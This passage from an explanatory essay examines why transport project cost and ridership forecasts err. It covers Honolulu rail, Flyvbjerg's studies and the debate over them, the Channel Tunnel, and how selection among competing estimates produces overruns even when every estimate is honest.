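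Pickrell wanted to extend this approach by having the federal government base its contribution on the estimate local officials had used when they chose the project, not a later, higher one. He thought it would be even better to give each city an annual sum to spend on transit as it liked, so that the city would bear the whole cost of a mistake. In the Buffalo example, the city would then have faced the full $36 million difference between the railway and the busway. Lave wanted consultants to return their fees if a forecast missed by more than a set margin.

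### New rules and better forecasts

Federal officials did not adopt the annual grant, but they changed how they judged projects. From 1984 they compared each proposal with a package of cheap improvements to the existing transport system. A 1991 law required them to consider environmental benefits, mobility and operating efficiency as well as cost-effectiveness, which made the ridership forecast less decisive. Later rules required cities to study how accurate their forecasts had been after a line opened. In 2003 the Federal Transit Administration, UMTA's successor, introduced software to calculate the travel time a project would save. According to Voulgaris, the software helped forecasters find many errors in their existing models.

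For a long time, a city with a poor rating could get around these rules by asking its representatives in Congress to reserve money for its project. In the 2007 fiscal year, 32 of the 66 projects the programme funded got their money only through such earmarks. The transport funding laws of 2012 and 2015 contained no earmarks. The 2012 law also led to shorter-range forecasts, as Pickrell had recommended twenty years earlier, because a city's economy is hard to predict decades ahead.

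Forecasts have improved since Pickrell's study. In *The Accuracy of Transit System Ridership Forecasts and Capital Cost Estimates*, Hardy, Doh and colleagues plotted the errors for 47 American projects planned between 1972 and 2005, using Pickrell's data, federal assessments and reports from transit agencies. Before 1992, planners mostly overestimated ridership and underestimated costs. After that, the errors were generally within 50 percent and leaned slightly in the opposite direction. Transit professionals told the researchers that federal officials had begun to insist on cautious assumptions. But the later projects included busways and extensions of existing lines, which may be easier to forecast than a city's first railway.

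Voulgaris examined this possibility by studying 67 completed projects and interviewing thirteen planners and forecasters. She found that ridership forecasts had steadily improved, as had the cost estimates that cities used when choosing a project. Cost estimates made just before construction had been fairly accurate all along. The earlier estimates improved partly because cities chose more modest projects that made small additions to existing networks. Estimates for cheaper projects were more accurate whether or not forecasters had become more honest.

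Ridership forecasts were more accurate for lines that took less time to build. Voulgaris found that they also improved over the years, even after she accounted for construction time and the type of line. Her interviews suggest that they improved because forecasters' view of their work changed, from promoting a project, to making the competition for grants fair, to helping local decisions. Changes in federal policy may have caused that shift, but thirteen people's recollections cannot establish it. The study also covers only completed projects, so it does not show whether forecasts improved for abandoned ones.

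### Honolulu

Cost estimates can still be too low, as a new railway in Honolulu shows. According to the Federal Transit Administration's *High Capacity Transit Corridor Project* (2015), the agency agreed in December 2012 to fund the city's plan for a 20-mile elevated line with 21 stations. The line was to cost $5.12 billion, open in January 2020 and carry 116,000 trips on an average weekday in 2030. Three years into the agreement, the Honolulu Authority for Rapid Transportation (HART), which is building the line, expected to exceed the budget by 10 to 15 percent. It blamed delays from a lawsuit and higher bids from contractors.

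The final cost is likely to be about twice the 2012 estimate. The Federal Transit Administration's *Amended Full Funding Grant Agreement*, which took effect in 2024, puts it at $9.93 billion for a shorter line of 18.9 miles and 19 stations, due to open fully in March 2031. The cost per mile has risen from $256 million to $526 million. Both figures include inflation, so the overrun in constant prices is smaller.

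Honolulu's taxpayers and tourists are paying for the increase. The agreement limits the main federal grant to its 2012 amount, $1.55 billion, and makes the city solely responsible for overruns. Luczak's *HART Takes Delivery of Final Trainset, $125MM in Federal Funding* reports that federal payments stopped in 2017 because of the overruns and delays, after the city had received about $806 million. They resumed in April 2024 (HART, 2024). State and local money was to cover $3.36 billion of the original cost, but local sources supply about $8.5 billion of the $10.2 billion in HART's *Honolulu Rail Transit Project Update* (2026).

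A fixed federal grant was therefore not enough to produce an accurate estimate. Pickrell had warned in 1992 that such limits would have little effect if the two sides agreed on them after the city had made its choice. Honolulu settled on an elevated line in 2006 and chose rail as the technology in 2008, four years before the grant agreement. Pickrell had also warned about local taxes reserved for transit, because a railway with its own tax does not have to compete with schools or roads for money. Most of Honolulu's money comes from a half-percent surcharge on goods and services, which raises about $360 million a year for rail.

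Forecast ridership has fallen as the cost has risen. Honolulu Civil Beat's *Daily Ridership Would Drop By Thousands If The Honolulu Rail Line Ends* (2022) gives the original forecast as 119,600 weekday boardings in 2030, slightly above the federal figure. HART lowered it to 100,600 for the full line in early 2022, and then to 84,000 for the shortened one. Trains carried nearly 12,000 passengers on an average weekday by the summer of 2026, with 16 miles and 13 stations open, according to Mass Transit's *Skyline sets ridership record as semester begins, city says* (2026). The record, set on 26 August, was 14,143.

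It is too early to call the ridership forecast a failure, for the reason Simon gave in defending Portland and Buffalo. The last three miles, which run through downtown, are unfinished, and many commuters have little use for a railway that stops short of downtown. But to reach even the reduced forecast, the finished line would have to carry seven times as many people as it does now.

The city had cut the final stretch to the original terminus, the Ala Moana Center shopping mall, because it could not afford it. Dayton (2026), in *New $4 Billion Plan Aims To Extend Honolulu Rail Line*, reports that in October a subcommittee of HART's board tentatively endorsed building that stretch and an extension at the western end. Together they would cost an estimated $4.8 billion at most, and the state legislature would probably have to extend the surcharge beyond 2030 to pay for them.

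## The study of 258 transport projects and the charge that forecasters lie

Pickrell's ten American projects were too few to show whether planners elsewhere made the same mistakes. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, at Aalborg University in Denmark, spent four years assembling a larger sample. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), they compared estimated and actual construction costs for 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries. They concluded that lying best explained the errors.

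The researchers considered all 343 projects they knew of for which they could get cost data, and rejected 85. They could not verify the figures for 27 of these, and 12 dated from before 1915, when there were no reliable price indices. For the other 46, the "actual" cost dated from before construction had finished. The remaining 258 projects opened between 1927 and 1998 and together cost about $90 billion in 1995 prices. Individual projects ranged from a $1.5 million stretch of road to one costing $8.5 billion. The researchers collected original data on 37 projects in five European countries and took most of the rest from earlier studies and audits, including Pickrell's.

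In 2005 the same researchers published a study comparing forecast and actual numbers of passengers or vehicles in each project's first full year of operation. It covered 208 projects in 14 countries, according to *Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2009). The table gives the results of both studies, with costs in constant prices.

| | Projects | Average difference from forecast | Standard deviation |
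|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of rail | 58 | +44.7% | 38.4 |
| Cost of bridges and tunnels | 33 | +33.8% | 62.4 |
| Cost of roads | 167 | +20.4% | 29.9 |
| Cost of all projects | 258 | +27.6% | 38.7 |
| Rail passengers | 25 | −51.4% | 28.1 |
| Road vehicles | 183 | +9.5% | 44.3 |

The standard deviation measures how far projects typically lie from the average. Railways one standard deviation below and above the average overrun went over their estimates by 6 and 83 percent. Flyvbjerg uses this spread to answer planners who say that inaccurate forecasts still rank projects correctly as long as they are all wrong by the same margin. Two railways with the same estimate of 100 might easily cost 106 and 183.

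Only twelve urban railways had data on both cost and traffic. On average, their costs were 40.3 percent higher than forecast and their traffic was 47.8 percent lower, so both errors occurred in the same group of projects.

The sample was not random, and the researchers thought it probably understated overruns. Managers with bad records have a reason to withhold their figures, and those who answer a questionnaire can choose the estimate and final cost that make the overrun look smallest. A group of Swedish roads with data from the national auditor had significantly higher overruns than the sample's roads as a whole. But the sample could also overstate overruns, because auditors and academics may prefer to study projects that went wrong. The 78 Dutch projects that Cantarelli and colleagues later examined overran by 16.5 percent on average, well below the 27.6 percent in the 2002 sample.

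### From persistent error to intent

Flyvbjerg and colleagues reached their conclusion by ruling out the alternatives:

1. If forecasters were making honest technical mistakes, they would overestimate costs about as often as they underestimated them. In fact, costs exceeded the estimate in 86 percent of projects.
2. If the cause was poor methods or inexperience, the errors would have shrunk as methods improved. They did not shrink over 70 years.
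3. If the cause was optimism, a whole profession would have had to go on deceiving itself for 70 years without learning from the results.
4. Promoters gain from low estimates and seldom suffer when these prove wrong, so deliberate understatement is the best remaining explanation.

The errors are certainly lopsided, with about 222 of the 258 projects overrunning their cost estimates. If overruns and underruns were equally likely, the number would be about 129, and chance would rarely change it by more than 16.

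Honest forecasts can produce more cost overruns than underruns. A cost can double or triple but cannot fall below zero, so a forecaster who gives the most likely cost will be too low on average. This effect is too small to explain the results. Under the lognormal distribution, a common model for such quantities, 86 percent of projects would exceed their most likely cost only if costs were so uncertain that the average overrun was about 475 percent.

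A better defence of the forecasters is that most surprises, such as difficult ground or new safety rules, add to costs. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues accept that nobody can predict which of these will affect a particular project, but argue that forecasters know from other projects that something will go wrong and could add an allowance for it. This is a fair criticism of the forecasts, but it does not show that the forecasters were dishonest. The students in Buehler's experiments also left out obstacles they had good reason to expect.

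The evidence that forecasts did not improve is less firm. The researchers knew the year of the decision to build for only 111 projects. They found no significant link between that year and the size of the overrun (p = 0.22, meaning chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong 22 percent of the time). The result was similar for the 246 projects with a known completion year. But overruns vary so much between projects that this test could easily miss a modest improvement. Planners may also have attempted harder projects as their methods got better. American transit forecasts did improve after the early 1990s, mostly too late to affect projects that opened by 1998. Still, Flyvbjerg and Bester found no improvement in their much larger sample either, so a large worldwide improvement is unlikely.

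The argument that professionals would have learned is the most doubtful, because planners who wait a decade or more for each result get little useful feedback. Flyvbjerg adds that forecasters do not mention optimism as a main cause when researchers ask them to explain their errors, but he accepts that they may be unaware of it. He also points out that most experiments on optimism used simple settings outside professional life. That makes it unclear whether the results apply to railway planners, but it is not evidence that they don't.

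Even if forecasters' errors follow their incentives, the forecasters may believe their own figures. In the anagram experiment, students offered money for speed predicted shorter times, although they gained nothing by doing so. Flyvbjerg and colleagues write that optimism "calculated on the basis of incentives" is really deception, but this assumes that people calculate it deliberately. A funder who favours low estimates can end up with overruns even when nobody has lied.

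The summary of the 2002 article states that error cannot explain the underestimates and that lying explains them best. The main text is more cautious. The researchers write there that they have not provided final proof, and they call for interviews or surveys with many forecasters.

Some forecasters who understate costs say they do it for the public good. They told Wachs that a high estimate would encourage contractors to spend more of the taxpayers' money. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues reply that a low estimate is more likely to waste money, since it can win approval for a project that is not worth building or displace a better one.

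### Why road traffic forecasts are different

Flyvbjerg accepts that the errors in road traffic forecasts look like honest technical mistakes. Half the forecasts were wrong by more than 20 percent, but about as many were too high as too low. Traffic averaged 9.5 percent above forecast. This gap is nearly three times the standard error of 3.3 (44.3 ÷ √183), so it is probably not due to chance, though a minority of roads with far more traffic than expected may have pulled the average up. On average, the forecasts were too low, the opposite of what optimism or misrepresentation would produce.

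If forecasters were simply optimistic, they would probably overestimate traffic on roads as well as railways. Competition for money may explain the difference, since rail projects usually have to compete for grants, while an American state transport department with a fixed road budget benefits from accurate estimates. In the 2002 sample, costs overran by an average of 8.4 percent on the 24 North American roads and 40.8 percent on the 19 North American railways. Costs on European roads overran by 22.4 percent, but the difference between European and North American roads could be due to chance.

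Rail traffic may also be harder to forecast. Most of the vehicles on a new road were probably already using other roads nearby, whereas a new railway depends on people changing how they travel. The American planners in Pickrell's study misjudged how passengers would respond, and an honest error of this kind could push many rail forecasts in the same direction.

Road costs are difficult to explain by optimism or lying alone. Promoters who were optimistic about a road, or lied to get it approved, would presumably overstate its traffic as well as understate its cost. The cost estimates were too low by a fifth, but the traffic forecasts were not inflated. This pattern fits better with unexpected events, which usually add to a project's cost but can raise or lower traffic. Such events probably also caused some of the overrun on railways, which would leave less of it to be explained by optimism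 and misrepresentation.

### What British planners said

Cost and traffic figures cannot show what a forecaster believed, so researchers have to ask. Flyvbjerg got the chance when the British Treasury encouraged departments to collect evidence on optimism in their estimates. The Department for Transport hired him and the consultancy COWI to advise on correcting it. For their resulting guidance, *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (2004), Flyvbjerg, Glenting and Rønnest interviewed public officials, planners and consultants who had helped to develop large British transport projects.

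One planner at a local transport authority said, "You will often as a planner know the real costs." The planner knew that budgets were too low but found it difficult to tell the politicians and private partners, who knew that high costs made national funding less likely. Another person said that promoters had to show every possible benefit because they were competing for scarce money, while few people examined the risks. A third described getting a project approved as "passing the test", which meant showing the project at its best until it got through. Flyvbjerg, who quotes these answers, adds that consultants admitted that they concentrated more on benefits than costs and said their clients had asked for this.

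The planner's remark is evidence of misrepresentation, because someone who knows that a budget is too low is not showing optimism bias. It also suggests how a false estimate can be approved with very little outright lying. The planner keeps quiet, and the politician who presents the budget may believe it or prefer not to ask. The other answers are more ambiguous, since people can present a project at its best and sincerely believe it is a good one.

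Flyvbjerg calls the answers typical but does not count them. He concludes that these interviews, together with the American ones by Wachs, rule out honest error as the cause where political pressure is high. That conclusion is too strong, because the interviews show that some forecasters knew their numbers were wrong, but not how much of the average overrun those forecasters caused. Wachs acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial. Planners may also misremember, because after a project has overrun, it is more comfortable to recall having known the real cost than to admit having got it wrong.

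### The dispute of 2018

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, attacked both the data and the conclusions of the 2002 study. They argued that "error or lie" was a false choice and that no evidence supported either delusion or deception as a cause of overruns. They attributed overruns mainly to the complexity of large projects and to changes in scope (what a project includes). Flyvbjerg, Ansar and twelve colleagues replied later that year in *Five things you should know about cost overrun* (2018). The tone was unusually hostile on both sides. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui used the word "myth" fifteen times, and Flyvbjerg and his colleagues accused them of "statistical ineptitude".

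The reply accepts that changes in scope cause overruns but denies that they are the root cause. It argues that planners know projects tend to grow and still fail to allow for it, because of optimism or political pressure. On this account, a biased plan leaves out things that the builders have to add later, and these additions cause the overrun.

A light rail line in Los Angeles shows why the two sides disagree. Its builders added safer level crossings, better sidewalks and new fences to the original plan, at substantial cost. One could argue that this made it a different, safer railway, and that comparing its cost with the original budget would be unfair. But Flyvbjerg and his co-authors suspected in 2002 that promoters often leave out safety costs on purpose and introduce them gradually. Settling the matter for a particular project would require finding out whether its planners could have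 foreseen the additions, which neither side did systematically.

The reply also claims that if scope changes and complexity were responsible, costs would come in below the estimate about as often as above it. That does not follow because builders may add to projects much more often than they cut them. Flyvbjerg's own research suggests that events after approval matter. He and his colleagues found that each year of delay after the decision to build added 4.64 percentage points to the overrun, or about $370 million for an $8 billion project.

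Flyvbjerg and his co-authors respond to the charge of a false choice by saying that they never claimed a project could suffer from only one of the two problems. They quote their own 2009 article, which called delusion and deception complementary. But the critics had some justification. The 2002 article was subtitled "Error or Lie?" and rejected optimism as a primary cause. In 2018 its defenders relied heavily on the planning fallacy and attributed overruns to psychological and political bias together. This position is more plausible, but it undermines the original argument for lying, because if the planning fallacy can keep professionals wrong for decades, then decades of error do not show that they were dishonest.

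The two sides also disagreed about the baseline for measuring overruns, much as Flyvbjerg and the managers of the Scandinavian crossings had. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui wanted to use the budget at the signing of the construction contract. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors considered that baseline right for judging contractors but not for judging the decision to build.

The critics were less successful in challenging the data. They argued that the sample was not representative, that it should have contained 383 projects, and that larger studies already existed. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had admitted in 2002 that the sample was probably unrepresentative. The five studies the critics put forward covered small American highway projects. In each study the average cost was below $5 million, compared with $349 million in the 2002 sample, and three of the studies appeared only after the article was written.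 Love's own earlier research also supports the finding that most projects overrun, since 55 of the 58 Australian projects he studied did.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also cited a report by the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, which found that most Australian projects came in close to their announced costs. Of the 542 projects in its main dataset, 34 percent overran. However, its researchers had removed 56 projects with especially large overruns, and they assumed no early overrun where they lacked data on early costs. Among 51 projects they investigated individually, 65 percent overran, by an average of 52 percent. The critics therefore had a stronger case about the causes of overruns than about how common they are.

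Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) continued the exchange in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, arguing that the support for the planning fallacy came from flaws in the research methods. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2019) responded with *On de-bunking “Fake News” in the post-truth era*, a short paper on reducing statistical error.

### Larger samples

Flyvbjerg and his colleagues kept adding to the original dataset, which grew into the 2,062 projects that Flyvbjerg and Bester analysed in 2021. The later study added dams, power plants, buildings and bus rapid transit (high-capacity bus lines, usually with their own lanes and stations). Because it partly extends the earlier study, it is not an independent check on it.

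Benefits fell short of forecasts by an average of 58 percent for bus rapid transit and 34 percent for rail, according to ENR's *Study*, an article in the construction trade press. Forecasts for roads, bridges, buildings and power plants were fairly accurate. The bus figure suggests that inflated ridership forecasts are not limited to rail, but the researchers warned that they had few data on benefits for most project types. The rail shortfall was much smaller than the 51.4 percent found in 2005 in a sample of only 25 railways, so anyone still using the older figure may be too pessimistic about a new line.

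The Reason Foundation's *Examining the causes of cost overruns on rail and road projects* reports that the average road cost 24 percent more than estimated and delivered 96 percent of its forecast benefits. These averages imply that forecasters overstated the benefit-cost ratio of a typical road by about 29 percent (1.24 ÷ 0.96 = 1.29). That is well below the 50 to 200 percent that Oxford's Saïd Business School gave when it announced the study's results, so a funder should not apply that range to every kind of project.

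ENR reports that unexpectedly high benefits more than made up for cost overruns in about a fifth of cases. For example, the toll-road bridge across Denmark's Great Belt had benefits 90 percent above the forecast and a cost overrun of about half that percentage.

By 2023 Flyvbjerg's database had grown to more than 16,000 projects of 25 types. Other researchers cannot freely inspect it, so its figures are hard to check. Flyvbjerg and colleagues explain that the organisations supplying the data often insist on confidentiality.

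A larger sample of projects makes the average errors more reliable, but it does not show what the forecasters intended. The database also cannot show which projects were worth building, because it records how many people used a project in its first year, not how much they gained. Whether a project was worth building depends partly on its forecast benefit-cost ratio. A road with a forecast ratio of 2 would still have a ratio of about 1.55 after average errors in cost and benefits. A railway with the same forecast would have a ratio of about 0.91 if it had the 34 percent benefit shortfall of the 2021 study and the 44.7 percent cost overrun of the 2002 one.

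## The Channel Tunnel: how competition for approval favours the most optimistic estimate

When promoters compete for approval, a low cost estimate helps a project win, whether its author lied, was too optimistic or made a mistake. Flyvbjerg's main example of this effect is the Channel Tunnel, a 50-kilometre railway tunnel between England and France that opened in 1994.

### How the two governments chose a scheme

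In April 1985 Nicholas Ridley, Britain's transport secretary, invited companies to submit proposals by 31 October for a bridge or tunnel across the Channel. According to Hansard (1985), the official record of debates in Parliament, he told MPs that neither the British nor the French government would contribute money or guarantee investors against commercial or technical risks. They would guarantee investors only against cancellation for political reasons.

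Several MPs doubted that anybody could raise the money on these terms. Sir David Price recalled that no promoter appearing before a parliamentary committee had been willing to pay for a link without a government guarantee. Teddy Taylor cited a unanimous review by five banks that reached the same conclusion. To win, a promoter therefore had to make a link look cheap and profitable enough for private investors to take the whole risk.

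The governments shortlisted four schemes. The costs in the table come from Global Infrastructure Hub's *The Channel Tunnel*, and the governments' views come from Ridley's announcement of the result on 20 January 1986 (Hansard, 1986).

| Scheme | Design | Stated cost | Governments' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurobridge | Suspended bridge | £5.0 billion | Too speculative |
| EuroRoute | Bridge, tunnel and bridge | £4.8 billion | Large technical risks |
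| Channel Tunnel Group | Three tunnels, with trains carrying road vehicles | £2.6 billion | Chosen |
| Channel Expressway | Four tunnels for road and rail | £2.5 billion | Large technical risks |

Ridley called the winning scheme "both less risky and less expensive". It used proven technology, did not obstruct shipping and was the least vulnerable to terrorists. The governments also wanted the scheme most likely to attract investors. According to Ridley's *1986 Statement on the Channel Tunnel*, both governments would have liked a link that people could drive through, but feared it might be too expensive to finance. The two expensive schemes both lost. Estates Gazette, a property magazine, complained that the governments had chosen "the cheapest method", though Channel Expressway had a slightly lower stated cost.

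The British government did not give investors its own forecasts of traffic and revenue. When an MP asked in December 1985 whether it would publish any, Ridley refused because he thought it wrong to influence the banks, according to Hansard (1985). The government used the promoters' traffic figures to estimate how many ferry workers would lose their jobs, but left investors to judge whether the tunnel would be profitable.

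The promoters formed a company, Eurotunnel, which forecast construction costs of £2.8 billion and total costs of £4.8 billion by 1993. It planned to raise £6 billion, 25 percent more than the forecast total, by selling £1 billion of shares and borrowing the rest. When it offered shares to the public, it told investors that 10 percent "would be a reasonable allowance" for unforeseen construction costs. The bridges and tunnels in the 2002 study overran by an average of 34 percent.

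The founding shareholders were banks and ten construction companies, and those ten companies also won the contract to build the tunnel. They could earn money from the construction even if later shareholders lost theirs, so they had a reason to want the project approved on a low estimate. This does not prove that they knew the estimate was too low.

### What the tunnel cost and what it earned

In constant prices, the Channel Tunnel cost 80 percent more to build and 140 percent more to finance than budgeted, and its revenue was about half the forecast. Revenue relative to construction cost was therefore about 28 percent of what investors had expected (0.5 ÷ 1.8). Flyvbjerg gives the return on the investment as minus 14.5 percent a year.

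The Global Infrastructure Hub attributes the extra construction cost to the complexity of the three-tunnel design, late equipment and safety changes. A commission of British and French officials asked for the safety changes after construction had started. Eurotunnel lost £925 million in its first year of operation, partly because of interest on its £8 billion debt.

Anguera (2006), in *The Channel Tunnel*, traced the missing revenue to two causes. Forecasters had accurately predicted the tunnel's share of cross-Channel traffic but greatly overestimated total traffic. The tunnel also had to fight a price war with the ferries to win that share, so its customers paid less than expected. Ridley had told MPs in February 1986 that the ferry companies were already talking of a 30 percent cut, and he called lower fares "excellent news". Lower fares saved travellers money, but they left the tunnel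 company with less revenue to repay its loans.

Anguera concluded that Britain would have been better off if the tunnel had never been built. Tunnels and Tunnelling, a trade magazine, relayed a newspaper report that put the loss at $18 billion. Users gained a lot, but mostly from lower fares rather than the time savings forecasters had expected to matter most. Lower fares benefit passengers at the expense of ferry and tunnel owners, so they add little to a country's total wealth.

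Ridley had also promised that the tunnel would cost taxpayers nothing. But state-owned British Rail spent about $1.9 billion (roughly £1 billion) on related works. Ridley had mentioned £290 million to £390 million in 1986, though the two figures may not cover the same works. The British, French and Belgian railways also agreed to pay Eurotunnel a minimum charge for its first 12 years, which shifted some of the risk from its investors to the railways.

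Later developments are more favourable to the tunnel. Eurotunnel restructured its debts and made its first annual profit, of €1 million, in 2007. By 2016 the goods passing through the tunnel were worth the equivalent of 26 percent of Britain's trade with the European Union. *Economic footprint of the Channel Tunnel fixed link* (2019), a report from Getlink, formerly Eurotunnel, adds benefits to holidaymakers and spending by foreign tourists. Heddebaut and Ernecq's *Does the "Tunnel Effect" Still Remain in 2016?* credits the tunnel and its high-speed trains with opening up the Nord-Pas de Calais region of France. Ernecq had been the region's chief executive and had worked on the tunnel in its early stages.

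None of this refutes Anguera. The value of the trade shows how much people use the tunnel, but ferries could have carried many of the same goods. The profit came after lenders had exchanged debt for shares, so it suggests the tunnel is worth running now that it exists, not that it was worth building. Anguera wrote only about a decade after the tunnel opened, and it may last for a century or more, but his longer-term projection was also unfavourable. Distant benefits also count for little in such calculations. At a discount rate of 3.5 percent, £1 in 50 years' time is worth 18 pence today.

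### Survival of the unfittest

Flyvbjerg summarises how promoters get projects approved in a formula:

Underestimated costs + overestimated benefits = funding

A funder who picks the projects that look best on paper will tend to pick those with the most flattering estimates. Among projects of equal real merit, these will go furthest over budget and fall furthest short of their promised benefits. Flyvbjerg calls this "survival of the un-fittest". His second example is the railway tunnel under Denmark's Great Belt, which opened three years after the Channel Tunnel. Its costs overran by 120 percent, and revenue from a nearby motorway bridge had to help pay for it.

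Forecasting errors preserve the ranking of projects only if they are similar for every project, and in Flyvbjerg's data they vary widely. Suppose three railways have true benefit-cost ratios of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. If promoters overstate each ratio by 50 percent, the funder sees 1.8, 1.5 and 1.2. The ranking is still correct, but the worst railway now appears worth building. If promoters instead report the first ratio accurately but overstate the second by 50 percent and the third by 150 percent, the funder sees 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0, and picks the worst railway.

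Uneven errors can change the ranking of projects without making it useless. Eliasson and Fosgerau proved that projects chosen on uncertain estimates are still better, on average, than projects chosen at random, provided that better projects tend to get better estimates. They tested this with 461 road and rail projects that competed for places in a Swedish investment plan. They treated the official figures as the truth, added random errors and selected the 100 projects that then looked best. Even with large errors, the selected projects had a much higher average benefit-cost ratio than the full set of candidates. The name "survival of the unfittest" is therefore too strong for honest errors. It fits better if the promoters of weak projects exaggerate the most, and they have reason to, because strong projects can win without exaggeration.

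The Channel Tunnel is an imperfect example of this process. Nobody knows what the three losing schemes would have cost, so the winner may not have had the most optimistic estimate. The overestimate of cross-Channel traffic would have hurt any of the four schemes. Before he had seen any proposals, Ridley already expected that traffic to double by 2000, so the choice between schemes cannot explain the error. However, a more realistic traffic forecast might have persuaded investors not to fund any link.

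### Disappointment without deceit

The selection effect can be large even in a simple case. Suppose ten projects each have a true benefit-cost ratio of 1.0. Their promoters make independent, honest estimates that are right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest of ten such estimates is typically 1.54 standard deviations above the truth, so the best-looking project has an estimated ratio of about 1.46 (1 + 0.3 × 1.54). A funder who chooses that project expects a net gain of 46 pence for each pound spent, but the true net gain is zero.

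| Number of honest candidates | Average estimate for the best-looking one | Chance that it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.17 | 75% |
| 3 | 1.25 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 1.35 | 97% |
| 10 | 1.46 | 99.9% |

The same arithmetic applies to costs. A funder who always took the cheapest-looking of three equally expensive projects would see overruns 87.5 percent of the time, even if every estimate was honest. That is close to the 86 percent of projects that overran in the 2002 study. Selection could therefore produce errors as lopsided as those from which Flyvbjerg and his colleagues inferred lying. But the effect is strongest when the candidates are equally good, and few funders choose on cost alone.

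If one of the ten promoters adds 0.5 to an honest estimate, that project wins about 57 percent of the time instead of 10 percent. The average estimate for the winning project rises only from 1.46 to 1.61, so a funder who looked at the average disappointment would have trouble detecting the cheating. If all ten promoters add 0.5, each again wins 10 percent of the time, and the winning estimate averages 1.96. A promoter who stayed honest against nine exaggerators would win less than 1 percent of the time. Competition can thus make exaggeration normal even among people who would rather be honest, and it rewards sincere optimists in the same way.

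Researchers had studied the effect of selection long before anyone applied it to Flyvbjerg's data. In 1984 J. Richard Harrison and James March described how people who choose the most promising option tend to be disappointed, and called the gap between result and estimate "postdecision surprise". Two years later, the economists James Quirk and Katsuaki Terasawa applied the idea to pioneer projects, which are the first of their kind. Engineers have little experience to draw on when estimating such projects, so the errors are large and selection can cause large overruns.

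Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its best-known name and a general proof. It assumes only that each estimate is right on average, and it takes three steps:

1. The chosen project has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the project that is truly best.
2. The estimate for the truly best project is, on average, equal to its true value.
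3. The true value of the best project is at least as high as that of the chosen one.

On average, then, the chosen project's estimated value is at least as high as its true value, and usually higher if errors can affect the choice.

The disappointment shrinks when the candidates differ more in quality, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. They published a correction (2007) after a reader found an error in their simulation. Suppose three projects have true ratios of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, and the estimates again have a standard deviation of 0.3. The funder picks the best project 73 percent of the time, but the chosen project's estimate is still 0.16 too high on average. The uncorrected figure would have been 0.07.

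The effect is weaker when the candidates share the same errors. If the estimates for a set of railways all depend on the same forecast of population growth, a mistake in that forecast raises or lowers them all and doesn't help any one railway win approval. Most of the error in Buffalo's 26 forecasts was probably shared in this way.

### Correcting the winning estimate

Smith and Winkler proposed a remedy they described as "disciplined skepticism". The funder treats each estimate as a noisy measurement and moves it towards the average for similar projects. In the simplest version:

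Corrected estimate = average + weight × (estimate − average)

Weight = variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

Suppose the candidates' true ratios average 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.2. An unusual tunnel has an estimated ratio of 1.5, with an error standard deviation of 0.3, and an ordinary road has an estimated ratio of 1.3, with an error standard deviation of 0.1. Squaring the standard deviations to get the variances gives weights of 0.31 for the tunnel and 0.8 for the road. The corrected ratios are therefore 1.15 for the tunnel and 1.24 for the road, so the funder should now prefer the road. Kahneman and Tversky's five-step correction for the planning fallacy works in the same way.

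Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asks where a funder would get the probabilities that this method needs. Finished projects can supply some of them, but those projects were already selected, so their errors are not typical of all candidates. The correction also assumes that estimates are honest on average. A promoter who added 0.5 to the tunnel's ratio would still gain 0.15 after the correction, and could add more to offset it.

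A funder might instead demand a higher benefit-cost ratio from every project. Eliasson and Fosgerau showed that this raises the average quality of chosen projects but also increases the average disappointment, because a project then needs a luckier estimate to pass. A stricter government's forecasts could therefore look worse even though it was choosing better projects.

### Telling selection from deception

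Selection alone can produce overruns of a realistic size. In Eliasson and Fosgerau's simulations, honest errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 led to average errors of about 15 percent in both the estimated costs and the estimated benefits of the chosen projects. A standard deviation of 0.5 led to average errors of about 30 percent. When the standard deviation was 0.4 and only a tenth of the candidates were chosen, cost estimates were almost 40 percent too low. For comparison, the average overruns in 21 earlier studies ranged from zero to 50 percent.

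These results depend on funders paying attention to the estimates, and studies disagree about how much benefit-cost ratios influence decisions. But if funders ignored the estimates, promoters would have little reason to falsify them either. Selection also cannot easily explain the road traffic forecasts in Flyvbjerg's data. If funders had favoured the roads with the highest forecasts, actual traffic should have been lower than forecast, but it was 9.5 percent higher on average.

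The most direct way to test whether selection or understated costs cause the overruns would be to build the rejected projects. If all the promoters were honest and selection caused the overruns, the rejected projects would tend to cost less than estimated, because errors would cancel out across all the candidates. They would tend to overrun too if all the promoters understated their costs. No funder will pay for this, but independent engineers could re-estimate a sample of rejected projects, or researchers could follow projects that a government rejected once and built later.

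Eliasson and Fosgerau offer a test that uses only finished projects. In their model, overestimates should be larger for projects that turn out badly, because a poor project needs a larger chance error in its favour to win approval. But a poor project also needs more deliberate exaggeration, so finding this pattern would not show whether chance or misrepresentation caused it.

Cases without competition are informative, but they need careful choice. Where money arrives whatever the forecast, promoters have no reason to lie and funders do not select, so accurate estimates there are compatible with either explanation. This limits what one can conclude from the small overruns on North American roads, which mostly did not have to compete for grants. Two other situations would be more useful:

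- If a funder approves nearly every proposal but still requires a favourable forecast, promoters have a reason to exaggerate and selection has little effect. Large errors would point to deception or optimism.
- If the forecasters have no stake in the result but the funder chooses among many candidates, deception is unlikely. Large errors would point to selection or optimism.

Sweden comes close to the second situation. The Swedish Transport Administration estimates the costs of all national projects, and its budget does not depend on whether any particular project goes ahead. Eliasson, who works there as well as at Linköping University, sees no reason for it to understate costs systematically. Even so, its estimates rose by almost 60 percent on average between when a project first entered the national plan and when it was ready to build. Large increases can therefore occur even when the forecaster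 has no obvious motive to lie.

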